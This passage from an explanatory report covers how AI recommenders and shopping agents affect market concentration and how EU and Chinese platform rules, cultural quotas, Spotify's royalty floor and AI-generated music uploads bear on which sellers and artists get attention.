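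Market forces can also make choices less uniform. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the carriers. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to the choices. A haulier with full lorries has to turn customers away, but a seller of music downloads has no such limit, so its market may not correct itself in this way.

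All of these results come from mock shops, simulations or test questions, so none measures what assistants buy for real customers. The models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment also date from 2025. The available data from real shops address other questions. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail, including an analysis of how an AI tool's effect on sales varied with market concentration. Sales with the tool were 4.2% lower in more concentrated markets and 5.1% lower in less concentrated ones, but neither change differs reliably from zero, and nor does the gap between them (p = 0.91). The analysis did not test whether the tool made any market more concentrated. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with an AI assistant on a livestream shopping platform, but that assistant worked for the sellers and did not choose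 between them.

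## What do platform rules and laws require?

Neither EU law nor China's rules on recommendation algorithms require a platform to show an item because few people have seen it. Laws on film and music come closest because they reserve space for works from a particular place or in a particular language, but a national hit qualifies just as an obscure title does. Other laws require platforms to explain their rankings or forbid them from favouring their own products. Some platforms also have their own rules about which suppliers get paid.

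### Explaining the ranking

The EU's main rule for sellers is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the platform-to-business or P2B regulation. It covers marketplaces, app stores and similar services through which businesses reach consumers. Article 5 requires these services to state in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why those matter more than others. If sellers can pay for a better position, the terms must also explain how they can do so and what effect paying has. The services don't have to disclose their algorithms.

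A marketplace could comply by stating that it ranks products mainly by past sales. This would tell a new seller of walking boots why hers are on page nine, but it would not improve their ranking. The regulation gives some protection against demotion, since its preamble counts lowering a product's ranking as a possible restriction. A service that restricts a product must give the seller a statement of reasons, but a seller whose product never rose gets no such statement.

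The regulation still applies in December 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it, including the ranking article, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted to keep more of it. The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, kept the ranking article indefinitely, and a June note left that compromise in place. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but final talks cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February.

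Regulators have made little use of the P2B regulation. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, calls it "dormant for most of its six-year existence". The note gives two exceptions. Italy's regulator ordered the Austrian marketplace Refurbed to reword its contract terms in November 2025, and Booking reworded its own in January 2026 after action by the French regulator.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), in full effect since February 2024, entitles users to similar information. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, Article 27 requires all online platforms to tell users how their recommender systems work. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including any that come from their recommenders, and offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

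The listed risks include harm to media pluralism, so a regulator could perhaps object to a feed that sends nearly all readers to a few publishers. Concentration of sales among shops or musicians is not on the list.

The option without profiling could even increase concentration. The DSA does not specify what should replace the personalised list, so a platform could offer a list of the newest uploads or of the most popular ones. In the Netflix simulation, a popularity list made viewing much more concentrated. These rules do not cover Netflix, because it chooses its catalogue and does not host other people's uploads, but a popularity list could have the same effect on a platform that they do cover.

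The option may have few users. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi (2026) filed a complaint against YouTube, alleging that the setting is counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

### Favouring one's own products

The P2B regulation allows a marketplace to rank its own products above those of other sellers as long as it discloses this in its terms and gives the main reasons. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to rank their own services more favourably than those of other companies, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

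On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and €430 million over its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission found that Google Search had favoured nine of the company's own services. These ranged from shopping boxes to a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

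The ban on self-preferencing helps independent suppliers, but it doesn't distinguish popular ones from unpopular ones. If Google removes a shopping box from the top of a page, the next result moves up, and that will often be a large comparison site. A gatekeeper also appears free to rank everything by past sales, as long as it ranks its own products the same way.

The DMA borrows some definitions from the P2B regulation. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) argues that legislators would therefore have to renegotiate the DMA before they could repeal the P2B regulation.

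### China's rules on algorithms

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to feeds, search rankings, trending lists and software that assigns work to delivery drivers. Like the DSA, they require services to explain the basic principles of their recommendations and to let users switch off personalisation.

Articles 12 and 14 deal more directly with how attention is spread. Article 12 encourages but doesn't require services to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content. Article 14 bans using algorithms to block information, recommend something excessively, or manipulate charts and search rankings. It could therefore apply to a platform that fakes popularity, but an item that became popular through an ordinary feedback loop would probably not count as manipulated.

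Article 11 requires services to give prominent positions, such as the front page and the trending list, to content that reflects "mainstream values". The state thus influences which works get the most valuable slots, based on whether they are politically acceptable.

The provisions protect consumers from unfair price differences and delivery workers from harsh scheduling, but they do not guarantee merchants or video creators an audience. The older E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, may work against small merchants. It requires marketplaces to let shoppers sort search results in several ways, including by sales, which puts products without sales last.

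In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies began a campaign against algorithm abuses, which ran until February 2025. They told platforms to publish how their trending lists work, to make recommendations more varied, and to prevent "information cocoons", in which a person sees only more of what she has already watched. The last two demands are about individual diversity. A platform could meet them by adding the same few hits from other genres to everyone's feed, which would increase concentration, as in the earlier example of four listeners.

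Since October 2025, China's revised law against unfair competition has forbidden platforms from forcing sellers to price goods below cost. This could keep some small shops in business, but it does not make their products more visible.

### Space for European, Canadian and French-language works

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence. The Commission's guidelines base the share on the number of titles and count each season of a series as one title.

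Suppose a service has 1,000 titles, of which 250 are European. It can reach 30% by adding 72 European titles or by dropping 167 others. Neither change requires anyone to watch a European film, and the 72 added titles can be the cheapest available. The duty to give European works prominence is closer to a rule about exposure, but the directive does not define prominence. Its preamble gives examples such as a dedicated section on the home page or a minimum share of promotional banners. A service could do either using only well-known European films.

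Canada has long used quotas for radio. At least 35% of the popular music that commercial stations play each week must be Canadian, and on French-language stations at least 65% of the popular vocal music must be in French. A radio quota directly determines what the audience hears because every listener to a station gets the same songs, whereas a listener on a streaming service can skip a song or ignore a row of them.

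The Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended Canadian broadcasting law to internet services. It lets the regulator, the CRTC, issue orders about the discoverability of Canadian works, meaning how easily people come across them, but not orders that require a specific algorithm or source code. The CRTC could therefore ask a streaming service to show a visible row of Canadian songs, but could not tell it how to calculate its recommendation scores.

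While Parliament was debating the law, YouTube argued that it could backfire on Canadian creators. Suppose a video gets clicks from 10% of the 10,000 people YouTube would normally show it to. If the rules lead YouTube to show it to another 10,000 people, and only 2% of them click, its overall click rate drops to 6%. A recommender that learns from that rate would then show the video less, including to viewers abroad, where Canadian creators often have most of their audience.

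This is a risk for a simple recommender, but it can be avoided. Zalando's model accounted for an item's position, and a video service could similarly account for showings in a reserved slot. YouTube also had a commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

In December 2025, Quebec passed its own law on the discoverability of French-language culture on music and video platforms. The law leaves the required amounts of French-language content to later regulations.

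The effects of these rules are hard to measure because each rule applies to a whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Recommenders may need correcting in smaller markets, since most models in Lesota and colleagues' simulations reduced the share of local music. But a service that has to give three slots out of ten to songs in French will probably choose the three biggest French-language hits. This would raise the share of French-language music, but could make its leading artists even more dominant.

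### Spotify's payment floor

Since early 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks that had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't directly change what the recommender shows.

When Spotify announced its 1,000-stream floor for royalties in November 2023, it said that tens of millions of tracks had between one and 1,000 streams a year and earned an average of three cents a month each. Much of this money never reached the musicians, because the distributors that deliver independent musicians' tracks often charge a fee for withdrawals or set a minimum amount. Spotify put the total for these tracks at about $40 million a year. It divides this money among the tracks above the floor in proportion to their streams and keeps none of it. Spotify also wanted to discourage people from uploading huge numbers of tracks to collect a few cents from each.

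The floor affects most tracks but very little listening. The data company Luminate counted 202 million tracks on streaming services in 2024, and about 87% of them had 1,000 plays or fewer that year. On Spotify, tracks above the floor account for 99.5% of streams.

Redistributing the money therefore raises other payments by only about half a per cent. At roughly $3 per 1,000 streams, a musician with 100,000 streams a year earns $300 and gains about $1.50, while a star with a billion streams gains about $15,000. Critics object that this moves money from the least popular musicians mostly to the most popular.

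They also object that the floor applies to each track separately, so an artist with many recordings can earn less than an artist with one song and the same total streams. A jazz pianist whose ten recordings get 900 streams each receives nothing, while a singer whose one song gets 9,000 streams receives about $27.

The sums are so small that the threshold alone is unlikely to make many musicians give up. The stronger objection is that it is unfair to pay musicians nothing for work that people listened to. Spotify could have avoided much of the unfairness by setting the threshold per artist, or by letting small amounts accumulate until they were worth paying out.

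Its French rival Deezer chose in 2023 to count streams double for artists who reach 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners. This also favours artists with an established audience, but artists below these thresholds still earn something.

### Uploads made by AI

Deezer scans new music for tracks that are entirely AI-generated. It received about 10,000 of them a day in January 2025 and about 75,000 a day by April 2026, when they made up 44% of all new tracks. They accounted for 1% to 3% of listening, and Deezer classed 85% of those plays as fraudulent, usually because bots were playing the tracks to collect royalties. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, and the software may miss tracks from generators it does not recognise. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a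 year.

Payment floors make some of this fraud harder. If someone uploads 10,000 AI-made tracks and has bots play each one 500 times, those five million streams now earn nothing, but would have earned about $15,000 before the floor. The uploader can still get paid by having the bots play 5,000 tracks 1,000 times each, but the extra plays per track make the fraud easier to detect.

A promise of exposure has the opposite effect because it invites mass uploads. If 75,000 AI-generated tracks are 44% of the daily total, Deezer receives about 170,000 new tracks a day. Guaranteeing each of them 200 listeners would take 34 million plays a day, nearly 80% more than the 19 million needed for the human-made tracks alone, and 44% of the guaranteed plays would go to music that hardly anyone chooses to hear.

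Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. A service that excluded them could promise more to human musicians, but keeping that promise would depend on its AI detector. If the detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, about 95 human-made tracks a day would lose their guaranteed audience. Musicians who use AI for part of a song would also need to know how much AI use would exclude it.

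Cultural quotas face a similar difficulty, because software can produce any number of songs in French. A rule that counted only a song's language would be easy to satisfy without employing any musicians. The EU's film quota is harder to evade this way because it defines a European work partly by where its authors and workers live.
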